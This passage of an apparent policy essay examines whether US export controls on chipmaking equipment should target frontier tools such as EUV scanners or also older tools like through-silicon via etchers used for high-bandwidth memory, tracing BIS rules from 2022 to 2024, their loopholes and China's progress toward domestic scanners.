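# Should US export controls on chipmaking tools target the frontier, or also older tools such as those that make through-silicon vias?

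## How high-bandwidth memory is made, and how its tools can be controlled

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an artificial intelligence (AI) processor and supplies it with data. The chips are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the chips and link each one to its neighbours. In December 2024 the United States restricted the sale of HBM to China, whose factories make too little of it for the AI processors the country wants to build. China has to manufacture the HBM it cannot buy, largely with machines from American, Dutch and Japanese firms, so the United States has to decide which machines to withhold. Some are useful only for the most advanced chips. Others, including the machines that cut the vias, work at a far coarser scale, and some versions of them are also used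 to make ordinary products.

### Why a processor waits for its memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory again. The weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, take up 670 GB, according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on speeding up this fetching. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts the arithmetic at about two operations per byte of weights, while Nvidia's H100 processor can do nearly 600 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. When an H100 serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time.

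The H100's memory holds 80 GB and delivers about 3,000 GB a second, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Reading the whole memory once therefore takes about 27 milliseconds. A model that filled the memory and used every weight for every token could write at most about 37 tokens a second for one user, even if the processor's arithmetic speed doubled. One ordinary memory module delivers about 51 GB a second, so reading the same amount of data from it would take more than a second and a half.

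Operators can ease this memory limit by serving many users together, so that the processor fetches the weights once for all of them. Yuan and Long report that DeepSeek R1 uses about 0.6% of the arithmetic capacity of an eight-processor server, and that DeepSeek raised this to 20–25% by spreading the model over 144 processors with thousands of simultaneous users. (Their paper recommends a rival chip without HBM, so they have a reason to pick striking figures.) But each conversation also has its own cache of earlier text, which the processor must read too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that this part of the work remains limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the machine. Training does more arithmetic per byte, so it is more often limited by the processor's speed. But Patel and colleagues note that reinforcement learning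 now has models generate large amounts of text as they train, which brings the memory limit back.

Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave this memory bottleneck as its reason for restricting HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

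HBM relieves the shortage mainly by having many more data connections than ordinary memory. Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each. A connection on a stack of HBM3, the 2022 generation, runs at 6.4 gigabits a second, no faster than one on a good DDR5 server module. But the stack has 1,024 connections and the module has 64, so the stack delivers 16 times as much bandwidth. That many wires are practical only over a very short distance, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor. Space there is scarce, and the only way to add capacity is to stack memory chips on top of one another and connect them with through-silicon vias.

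Ma and Patterson give these maximum figures for the six generations so far:

| Generation | Introduced | Data pins | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | DRAM layers | Capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 |
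| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | R100 |

HBM4E comes next. Nvidia's roadmap pairs it with a processor, Rubin Ultra, that carries a full 1,024 GB.

### One stack through the factory

High-bandwidth memory production begins with making DRAM circuits on a silicon wafer. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with ultraviolet light, etch tools remove material according to the pattern, and deposition tools add films as thin as a single atomic layer. This cycle repeats many times. The circuit features are measured in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. Until December 2024, US rules counted DRAM as advanced when its half-pitch, half the distance between repeating lines, was 18 nm or less. Each memory cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which starts as a deep, narrow hole. In advanced DRAM,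 the mouth of that hole is less than 40 nm across, and Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, puts its depth at 40 to 60 times its width.

An etch tool then cuts holes for the vias. Zakaria gives these as 3–5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. Deposition and plating tools fill them with metal. A micrometre is a thousand nanometres, so a typical via is about a hundred times as wide as the capacitor holes on the same chip. The vias are around 40 micrometres apart.

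At this point the lower ends of the vias are still buried, because a standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick. A temporary bonder fixes the wafer to a carrier, a grinder takes silicon off the back, and a further etch exposes the metal. Deposition and plating tools then add small metal bumps to both faces to connect to the chips above and below. Up to HBM3E, the industry standard allowed a stack 720 micrometres of height, which leaves about 55 micrometres per layer, gaps included, for twelve DRAM chips and a base. Silicon that thin warps and breaks easily, so the wafer needs the carrier to support it.

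A bonder joins the separate chips into a stack, placing each one to within a few micrometres, and sometimes to within less than one. If each joining step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks work after eight steps and about 89% after twelve. Real losses are higher because small tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

The base die, a chip that routes signals in and out of the stack, sits underneath the DRAM. Memory makers long built it with their own DRAM processes, but for HBM4 most have switched to the processes used for logic chips (the chips that compute). Zakaria describes versions at 12 nm and at 5 nm and below. High-bandwidth memory, which has many micrometre-scale parts, therefore now also includes a chip made with nanometre-scale logic processes.

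Finally, a packaging plant mounts the finished stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab that carries the wiring between them. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, packed too densely for a circuit board. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* reported in December 2024 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity for CoWoS, its version of this step.

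### What "frontier" and "lagging-edge" measure

A frontier tool is a machine that factories need only for the most advanced logic or memory chips. The clearest example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, the newest kind of lithography machine. A lagging-edge tool is one that other machines surpassed long ago in making the smallest features, but that factories still use, including for parts of advanced products. Both terms describe how finely a machine works, not how much a product such as HBM depends on it.

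A via etcher makes much larger features than a lithography scanner does, but an HBM stack can't be made without vias. Patel and colleagues say that converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM mainly requires adding equipment for vias and bumps, and that via tooling is the main bottleneck. For this reason, the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of via capacity. EUV scanners have mattered less to HBM so far. Micron, the American memory maker, used only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines through several generations of DRAM and, by Zakaria's account, uses EUV for just one layer of its newest.

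The via etcher is not necessarily the better tool to control. A control takes away only what the buyer cannot get elsewhere, and coarse machines tend to be easier to copy than fine ones. Two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, already sell via etchers. A control can also hurt others besides its target. BIS distinguishes equipment that serves only advanced production from equipment it considers "node-agnostic", meaning that factories use it for both old and new generations of chip, or nodes. In the December 2024 rule, it moved seven items, including cleaning and annealing machines, from the stricter category to the looser one on these grounds. It put via etchers above a certain performance in the stricter category, so the legal categories do not simply follow precision.

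### Who makes the tools, and who makes the memory

Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Dutch (ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of the Chinese market. Their share varies by type of tool. Zakaria gives them 10% of the world market for dry etching tools, which include via etchers, but they are much further behind in lithography. Bonders are an exception to American, Dutch and Japanese dominance, because a South Korean firm, Hanmi, came close to a monopoly in the type that HBM makers use.

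The memory business is even more concentrated. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). China's main contender is its largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which came to HBM late and equipped its factories with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Wang estimates that HBM makes up at least half the cost of an AI chip.

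### Four ways to control a machine

US export controls usually require the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning the sale outright. BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications, and a "presumption of denial" has nearly the same effect as a ban. Controls differ in the test that decides whether a sale needs a licence.

One kind of export control depends on the machine itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List that describes goods by technical characteristics, and for some entries it requires a licence for every shipment to China and certain other countries, whoever the customer is. The strictest entry for chipmaking machines is 3B001. In December 2024 BIS introduced controls on 24 types of equipment, but not all of them apply country-wide. A country-wide control is the easiest kind to apply, because the seller needs to know only what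 the machine is and where it is going. McGuire prefers it for that reason, and because a machine that never enters China cannot change hands there. But it also denies the machine to factories making harmless chips, and the toolmaker loses the revenue from them.

An end-use control depends instead on what the machine will be used for. A seller may need a licence to ship an etch tool to a factory that makes advanced chips, but not to one that makes older kinds. This spares ordinary trade, but makes the control depend heavily on the definition of "advanced". BIS found that the 18 nm test for DRAM let factories fit in more memory, with more compact cells or by stacking chips, without crossing the threshold. It replaced the test with limits on memory cell area and memory density. It measures density over the footprint of the whole stack, so a tall stack can count as advanced even if its individual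 chips would not.

The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that an end-use control binds a seller who knows, or has reason to know, what the customer intends, and customers can lie. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Chinese chipmakers had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* also relays SemiAnalysis's complaint that most tools for 7 nm chips can plausibly go into a 28 nm factory, so the order itself gives the seller little reason for suspicion.

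End-user controls avoid the guesswork by naming the buyer. The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which specified exports require a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added 140 names in December 2024. A seller can check a name in minutes, but a company can set up a new subsidiary fairly quickly, so BIS has to keep updating the list. McGuire describes unlisted factories with ties to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs AI chips, across the street from listed ones.

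These three tests would achieve little if the customer could order the same machine from another country. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) addresses this by extending US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Earlier versions covered, for instance, chips that a Taiwanese factory made on American equipment. The December 2024 versions go further and cover a foreign chipmaking machine if it contains even one chip made with American tools. Since nearly every chip fits that description, CSIS observes that the rule could conceivably reach all the chipmaking equipment of any company in the world. BIS wrote two such rules, one for the most advanced tools going anywhere in China and another for a much longer list of tools going to certain buyers on the Entity List, whom it marks with a "Footnote 5".

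It then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, largely because it expected them to run their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. The exemption depends on where a machine is exported from, so the American rules can cover a Japanese or Dutch firm's machine shipped from a plant in Malaysia, for example, but not one shipped from the firm's home country. McGuire objects that the allies' own controls are narrower. They largely match the American list of tools barred from the whole country, but they do not stop less advanced machines from going to advanced Chinese factories, or most components from going to Chinese toolmakers. Under the 2024 rules, then, it was mainly up to the Japanese government whether a Japanese via etcher could go from Japan to a Chinese memory maker.

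## The October 2022 rule, which drew the line at advanced chips

For at least two decades, the United States let China buy chipmaking tools that were a few years behind the best, and the permitted level rose as the technology improved. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen, calls this a "sliding scale". In October 2022, BIS replaced it with fixed thresholds. A Chinese-owned factory whose chips crossed any one of them would lose its supply of American equipment, and would not regain it as technology elsewhere improved.

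### Three thresholds

The thresholds describe what a factory makes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a factory in China counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or from a node of 16/14 nm or below;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that keeps its data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

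A planar transistor is a switch that lies flat in the surface of the silicon. Flat transistors leak too much current when they are very small, so at around 16 nm chipmakers changed to a design that stands up from the surface like a fin. The logic threshold marks that change. Most of the chips in cars, appliances and industrial machinery fall on the older side of it, and the processors in recent phones and data centres fall on the newer side. The threshold was already well behind the frontier in 2022. TSMC had introduced its 7 nm process in 2018 and its 5 nm process in 2020, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), another SemiAnalysis study.

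NAND makers add storage by building more layers of cells on the same chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its NAND threshold on the number of layers. One commenter objected that NAND is sold everywhere. BIS (2023) replied that it had set the threshold high enough to separate widely sold memory from memory that matters for security, since advanced weapons need to store a lot of data and access it quickly.

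The DRAM threshold covered CXMT's newest process but did not account for stacking, a gap that BIS closed in December 2024. A factory that made 20 nm DRAM and stacked it into HBM would not have counted as advanced under the October 2022 rule.

BIS restricted a narrow set of factories but a very wide range of goods going to them. Sellers needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help make chips at an advanced factory. An American via etcher bound for a factory making 18 nm DRAM therefore needed a licence as early as 2022. Sellers of chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if they could not tell what the factory made. BIS would normally refuse applications, although it promised to consider those for American and allied companies' factories in China case by case.

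BIS also put a short list of machines under a country-wide control, and it required American citizens and firms to get a licence before supplying or servicing even foreign-made equipment at advanced factories. It expected all the tool provisions together to add about 80 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced processors.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS head Alan Estevez said he wanted to keep technologies with military uses from China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and security services. His colleague Thea Kendler pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to its surveillance of its own citizens. A year later, BIS told critics that it had used a "scalpel approach", with the narrowest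 restrictions that would serve the purpose.

### The argument for a scalpel

The reasons for a narrow line fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. A handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the most advanced tools.
2. China cannot replace those tools soon.
3. Advanced chips carry most of the military and AI value.
4. Selling China older tools pays for Western research and keeps ordinary chips plentiful.

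If all of these are true, the United States should withhold the most advanced tools and keep selling the rest, because a wider ban would cost more and add little security.

There is good evidence that few firms supply the tools for advanced chips. Fuller (2023), a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, reports that the Commerce Department counted eleven kinds of equipment that every advanced factory needed and only American firms made. For less advanced tools, new suppliers can emerge within a few years, as they did for etching. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to control exports of plasma etchers that cut straight down into the wafer. In 2014 the trade association SEMI told BIS that Chinese firms already made enough comparable machines, for features of 65 nm or less, to make the control ineffective. BIS (2015) agreed that buyers could get such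 machines abroad and lifted the control.

In 2023 BIS reused the same paragraph of its list for newer etchers that work with atomic precision. BIS said that only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, could supply them. This is the most convincing case for a narrow line, because Washington replaced a control on a machine China could make with a control on one it could not. A via etcher also cuts straight down, but its holes are far wider than the features either control was written for.

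How soon China can replace a tool depends on the type of tool and on the age of the process it serves. Fuller gives purchasing figures for three Chinese chipmakers, which add up as follows:

| Chipmaker | Main business | Period | Chinese share of etch tools bought | Chinese share of deposition tools bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Advanced NAND | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Huahong | Mostly older logic | January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
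| GTA | Older logic | January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

Chinese firms had no commercial sales in lithography, and in inspection and measurement they had got little further than the simplest tasks. Of the critical steps, they did best at etching. AMEC, one of the two Chinese firms that sell via etchers, claimed in a September 2023 marketing presentation that it would soon be able to supply every etcher of one major type that CXMT needed. Marketing claims may be exaggerated, but this one is consistent with the figures in the table. A control on an etcher is likely to stay useful for less time than a control on a lithography scanner, unless the etcher does something unusually difficult.

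On military and AI value, BIS argued that smaller features make chips faster and more efficient and let them store more data. That is true of a single chip, but an AI processor also depends on HBM, which requires the coarser machines that make vias. Even if the most valuable chips are the advanced ones, older tools may also matter for making them useful, which could justify controls on via tools.

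### Whether sales to China pay for research

Toolmakers fund research from their revenue, and China is one of their largest markets. Some argue that if American firms lose those sales, they will do less research, while foreign competitors will gain the revenue and do more. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren, both of California, warned the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies risked a "death spiral".

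Patel and colleagues checked this against two years of company accounts and found no evidence for it. The American toolmakers kept revenue near record levels through a slump in the chip industry, widened their margins and showed no sign of underfunding research. The chief executive of Applied Materials estimated that the rules had closed more than 10% of the Chinese market to the company, but it still grew faster than the equipment market as a whole. CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate.

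CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls and bought early, and by mid-2024 toolmakers' executives were describing customers with more machines than they could install. Demand also moves between countries. If a phone company cannot get its advanced chips from China, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea will buy the tools and make the chips instead. ASML's finance chief told investors that the company forecasts its sales from global demand for wafers, with little regard for which country processes them.

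These figures weaken the revenue argument less than they seem to. They come from years when American firms could sell China nearly everything outside a short list, so they show that narrow controls cost little revenue, but broad controls might cost more. Old-process tools have fewer alternative buyers because, as CSIS notes, companies elsewhere are wary of building old-process factories that would have to compete with China's. A firm that can't sell an EUV scanner to China can probably sell it to someone else, but it may not find another buyer for a machine that makes 65 nm chips.

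Selling the machine also does harm that does not appear in the accounts, because Chinese firms can learn from it. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese factories that put a domestic tool beside a Western one and run the same experiments on both until the domestic tool catches up. CSIS makes a deliberately extreme comparison with selling China nuclear submarines. The income would pay for some naval research, but China would learn much more by taking the submarines apart.

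Western carmakers and hospitals benefit when ordinary chips are cheap. But Patel and colleagues warn that a flood of them from China could put Western producers out of business, and some of those producers' chips go into weapons.

### What changed in October 2023

BIS revised the rule a year later, after receiving 43 sets of comments and after Huawei had embarrassed it by launching a phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm processor. It added machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and making EUV masks to the country-wide list, and tightened the limits on lithography. BIS said that, with limited exceptions, factories used the newly controlled tools only for logic chips beyond the 2022 threshold. It also extended the list from China and Macau to every country under an American arms embargo.

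Other changes narrowed the controls. Several entries had applied to equipment "capable of" a certain process, and toolmakers complained that this wording covered machines that had been in use for decades. One entry on tungsten deposition could apply to tools for 90 nm chips. BIS changed the wording to equipment "designed for" the process. Fuller objects that a machine designed for older chips but able to make newer ones can now escape the controls. Both complaints seem correct, and no wording avoids both, because the same machines can make both older and newer chips.

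BIS also excluded assembly, testing and packaging from the control on advanced factories, as long as the work does not change the chip's technology level. Makers of test equipment had asked for this exclusion. On a plain reading, it also helps companies that sell machines for stacking finished DRAM chips, since stacking does not change a chip's node.

The change that mattered most for HBM may have been a formula for calculating half-pitch, which BIS added after a commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule had none. Patel and colleagues report that the formula put CXMT's process a nanometre or two above the threshold, so the company was no longer restricted even though it hadn't changed its production. CXMT also renamed the process 19 nm, having previously called it 17 nm or 18.5 nm. Patel and colleagues hint that lobbying by Applied Materials, which has earned more than $3 billion from CXMT,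 played a part in lifting the restriction, but they show no direct evidence. Ordinary American tools for CXMT had needed a licence because its factories counted as advanced. Once they no longer did, via etchers could be shipped there without a licence until BIS listed the machines themselves in December 2024.

### Factories next door

Controls on certain factories work only if restricted tools don't reach them through other buyers or other factories. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and is barred from buying tools specific to 10 nm and below. According to Fuller, it ordered equipment in the name of its older factories even when only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use it. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai machines. SMIC made Huawei's 7 nm phone processor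 in the Shanghai factory.

Fuller attributes more of the blame to Washington than to SMIC's ingenuity. A source close to the American toolmakers told him that BIS was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. He cites only this one unnamed source, but the sales figures are consistent with the claim. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less to China for most of the three quarters after the rule, and then their sales there jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Chinese buyers were rushing to buy tools before new Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, but that explains ASML's orders better than those of the two American companies.

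Patel and colleagues found an arrangement that would be hard to police even with strict licensing. An automated overhead track, called a "wafer bridge", carries wafers between two adjacent SMIC factories. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips. The other can import most foreign tools because SMIC says it runs only older processes there. The two buildings operate as a single factory, but the regulations treat each building as a separate "facility".

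A commenter had raised the general problem with BIS, doubting that Washington could control a machine after it reached China. BIS replied that moving a tool to a restricted user already requires authorisation, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help run the equipment. This is a fair answer if the worry is that someone will load an etcher onto a truck. With a wafer bridge the etcher stays exactly where the licence says it should be, and the wafers travel to it. (Patel and colleagues infer from the layout that the buildings share tools; they did not observe wafers crossing.)

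Huawei appears to have copied the pattern on a larger scale. Patel and colleagues trace a network of chip factories under its control, including neighbours of the kind McGuire described. Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. They estimate that the network spent almost nothing on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2022 but would spend $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Together with SMIC and CXMT, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

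Some chipmaking equipment reached China legally from factories abroad. Patel and colleagues cite an etch chamber for the newest transistor designs that Lam Research could not ship to China from the United States but could sell there from its factory in Malaysia, as long as no Americans took part. CSIS found that American toolmakers' sales in China were nearly equal to exports of such tools from the United States in 2016 but about three times as large by 2024. The December 2024 foreign direct product rules targeted these sales from abroad.

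BIS put YMTC, the NAND maker, on the Entity List in December 2022 and, by Fuller's account, licensed sales to it much more strictly than sales to SMIC or CXMT. Lam's finance chief later said that Lam's main NAND customer in China "went away in '23". The control was effective when BIS named the company and then refused the licences. Washington could therefore correct loose licensing without moving the line, but machines that suit both old and new processes are harder to deal with.

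Patel and colleagues therefore want BIS to treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable and to presume that imported equipment is for restricted uses until someone proves otherwise. But they would let Western firms keep competing in the "easy" categories, where Chinese toolmakers will take the market regardless. They give etchers for insulating layers and copper as an example of a relatively mature tool. So even people who want much tighter controls see China's ability to replace a machine easily as a reason not to restrict it.

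### Whether controls make China build its own tools

Other critics say that controls, however broad or narrow, defeat themselves because they give China a reason to build what it used to buy. Soon after the October 2022 rule, Beijing announced a $143 billion fund for its chip industry, although it later said it was scaling the fund back. Chinese leaders had already seen the need for domestic chips in April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. In 2019, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time.

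CSIS replies that China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the controls. A Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology in 2006. A 2015 roadmap called for domestic firms to supply half of the tools for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of those for 20–14 nm by 2025, and to make their own EUV scanners by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without American export controls pushing it to do so. The eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had been raising their research spending very fast since 2015, and the growth slowed a little after 2021, when the controls became much stricter.

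Fuller's purchasing figures support CSIS on the timing, at least for the October 2022 rule. Chinese toolmakers had already won most of GTA's etcher business by then, so the rule cannot have caused this, though earlier American measures against Huawei and SMIC could have.

YMTC's campaign complicates both sides' arguments. No significant American control applied to the company in 2019, which suggests that leniency towards a particular firm does not reassure it. But YMTC acted because it feared future controls, so the threat clearly influenced it. CSIS concedes that controls made China want its own tools more, but argues that wanting them is not enough to produce them, since the 2022 rule also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise.

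The rule backed its narrow control on advanced chip factories with a broader one on supplies to Chinese toolmakers, which applied whether their machines made older chips or advanced ones. In 2023 BIS refused to exempt supplies for machines that make older chips, reasoning that a Chinese industry able to make general-purpose tools would eventually make the control on advanced factories pointless. The restriction covered only items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS gave Western toolmakers until the end of 2025 to find suppliers elsewhere for their less sensitive parts.

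Neither side can show what China would have done without the controls, and a target in a government plan does not prove that a country would have met it. The effect on customers is easier to trace. A chipmaker that can buy from Lam has little reason to risk its yield, the share of its chips that work, on an unproven domestic machine. Fuller expects Chinese factories to lose interest in local suppliers, except for simple tools, whenever American licensing is loose. A ban makes them want local tools at once. They still have no domestic scanner to buy, but a ban on an etcher that AMEC can almost make gives AMEC customers and the factory experience it needs to improve.

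## Lithography, the frontier tool that sets the ceiling

The case for controlling frontier tools is strongest in lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind. SMEE, a Chinese scanner maker founded with state backing in 2002, has sold almost nothing for the demanding steps of chipmaking. ASML makes all EUV scanners and nearly all immersion DUV scanners. Each patterned layer of a logic or memory chip starts in a scanner, so limiting scanners affects both the AI processor and the memory beside it.

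### How finely a scanner can print

According to the pseudonymous engineer Lithos Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), the finest feature a scanner can print follows from a nineteenth-century formula:

finest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ lens size

Lens size here means the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 describes how blurred an image the factory can work with. An immersion DUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water has the same effect as a bigger lens and brings the aperture to about 1.35. The lowest practical k1 is 0.27, so the finest feature is 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 38 nm.

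EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, a fourteenth as long. Standard EUV machines have a much smaller aperture, about 0.33, which cancels part of the gain, but the same formula still gives about 11 nm. The hard part is producing and steering the light. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes how a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to make the light, and how mirrors have to guide it because almost every material absorbs it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150–400 million.

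### Several rounds for one layer

A single immersion exposure is too coarse for the tightest layers of a 7 nm chip. ("7 nm" is a name rather than a measurement, but the tightest lines are still only about half as wide as immersion's 38 nm limit.) Chipmakers therefore use multipatterning, which builds one layer from several rounds of printing. In the simplest version, the scanner prints half of the lines, the factory etches them, and the scanner prints the other half in the gaps.

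A self-aligned version needs fewer exposures. The factory prints a line, coats both of its sides with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two walls of film in its place. Doing this twice turns one line into four and reduces 38 nm to just under 10 nm. This method relies less on the scanner and more on deposition and etch tools, which China increasingly makes itself. Graphien warned in 2023 that the method would be hard to police because many of the tools are also used for much older processes.

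Multipatterning takes extra time. AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in making a 7 nm logic chip and says a factory without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. It estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. A 7 nm process needs about 19 multipatterning masks without EUV, compared with about 10 for a similar process with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

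It also lowers yield, because each new exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Engineers call this alignment error "overlay". Factories normally send a wafer to whichever scanner is free, which according to Graphien nearly doubles overlay compared with keeping the wafer on one machine. To reduce it, a factory can reserve a scanner for the critical layers, run it more slowly, measure more often, or strip and reprint bad layers. All of these use scanner time, so a factory that has to reprint 30% of its wafers needs 30% more scanners.

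### From the EUV block to the overlay limits

The first commercial electronics made with EUV appeared in 2019 (VerWey, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, 2024). That same year, the US government persuaded the Netherlands to block sales of the machines to China. According to The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021), Washington was concerned that EUV could quickly improve China's military, surveillance and AI technology. Graphien reports that the Commerce Department also believed factories needed EUV to make 7 nm chips in volume, so a ban would hold China at 10 nm.

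That belief was wrong, or at least too simple. TSMC's first 7 nm process had already used immersion scanners, and SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made the same way by 2022. The block on EUV has mostly held, and AEI says no EUV machine has been exported to China since 2019. But *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one machine had gone astray. A single machine would be more useful to engineers studying it than to a factory, since even the first EUV customers bought dozens.

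Governments found it harder to decide which immersion DUV scanners to control. The October 2022 American rule covered scanners that could print 45 nm or less, which should have included all immersion machines. But BIS told exporters to calculate resolution with a k1 of 0.35, which gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner (0.35 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35), so the rule covered none of them.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal agreement in January 2023, and the Dutch rules that followed used a k1 of 0.25. That covered every immersion scanner, so the Dutch used overlay to separate the models. From September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and anything better, but not the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 machine with slightly worse overlay. In October 2023, an American rule extended the overlay limit to the 1980Di for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch began to require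 licences for it in September 2024, but have continued to approve many sales.

Graphien judged in 2023 that the new American limits would probably block 7 nm logic and might stop CXMT at 18 nm DRAM, but SMIC has since moved beyond its first 7 nm process and CXMT has moved to a finer generation of DRAM. Graphien had assumed that the limits would cut off machines like the 1980Di, but Chinese buyers then imported more of them than ever.

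### Whether China can build its own scanner

A control on scanners loses its value once China can make them. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when that will be. A Chinese firm, Yuliangsheng, had a prototype immersion scanner in 2025 that the forecasters consider similar to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight years to get from those machines to the 1980Di, and TSMC took eleven to reach commercial 7 nm production. At the same pace, China would get there in 2033–2036. A second method compares the development of the two industries as a whole and gives 2032–2038. For EUV, the two methods give dates from 2037 to 2044.

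These dates are for large-scale chip production, not the first working machine, and are based on one company's experience. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former staff, take its machines apart and use AI systems that ASML never had. But they need lasers, optics and photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) from suppliers with far less experience than ASML's. Chinese firms have under 1% of the market for immersion photoresist. An EUV prototype reported in December 2025 can produce some EUV light but is far from making a working chip.

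News since the forecast suggests that immersion scanners may arrive near the early end of its range. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, relays a July report that Chinese firms have begun producing them, with about five due in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that the Chinese government's 2015 roadmap set 2025 as the target for immersion machines. China may therefore have missed it by only a year or so. But nobody has published the new machines' speed or overlay, and five a year is under 4% of what ASML delivers.

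### What the limits do to logic chips

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, puts 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studied Huawei's chips in 2026. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors, puts 224 million in the same area. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's until 2030. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC will have moved to a newer process by then.

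Yield makes the gap wider. Defects land more or less at random, so the chance that a chip has none falls exponentially with its area:

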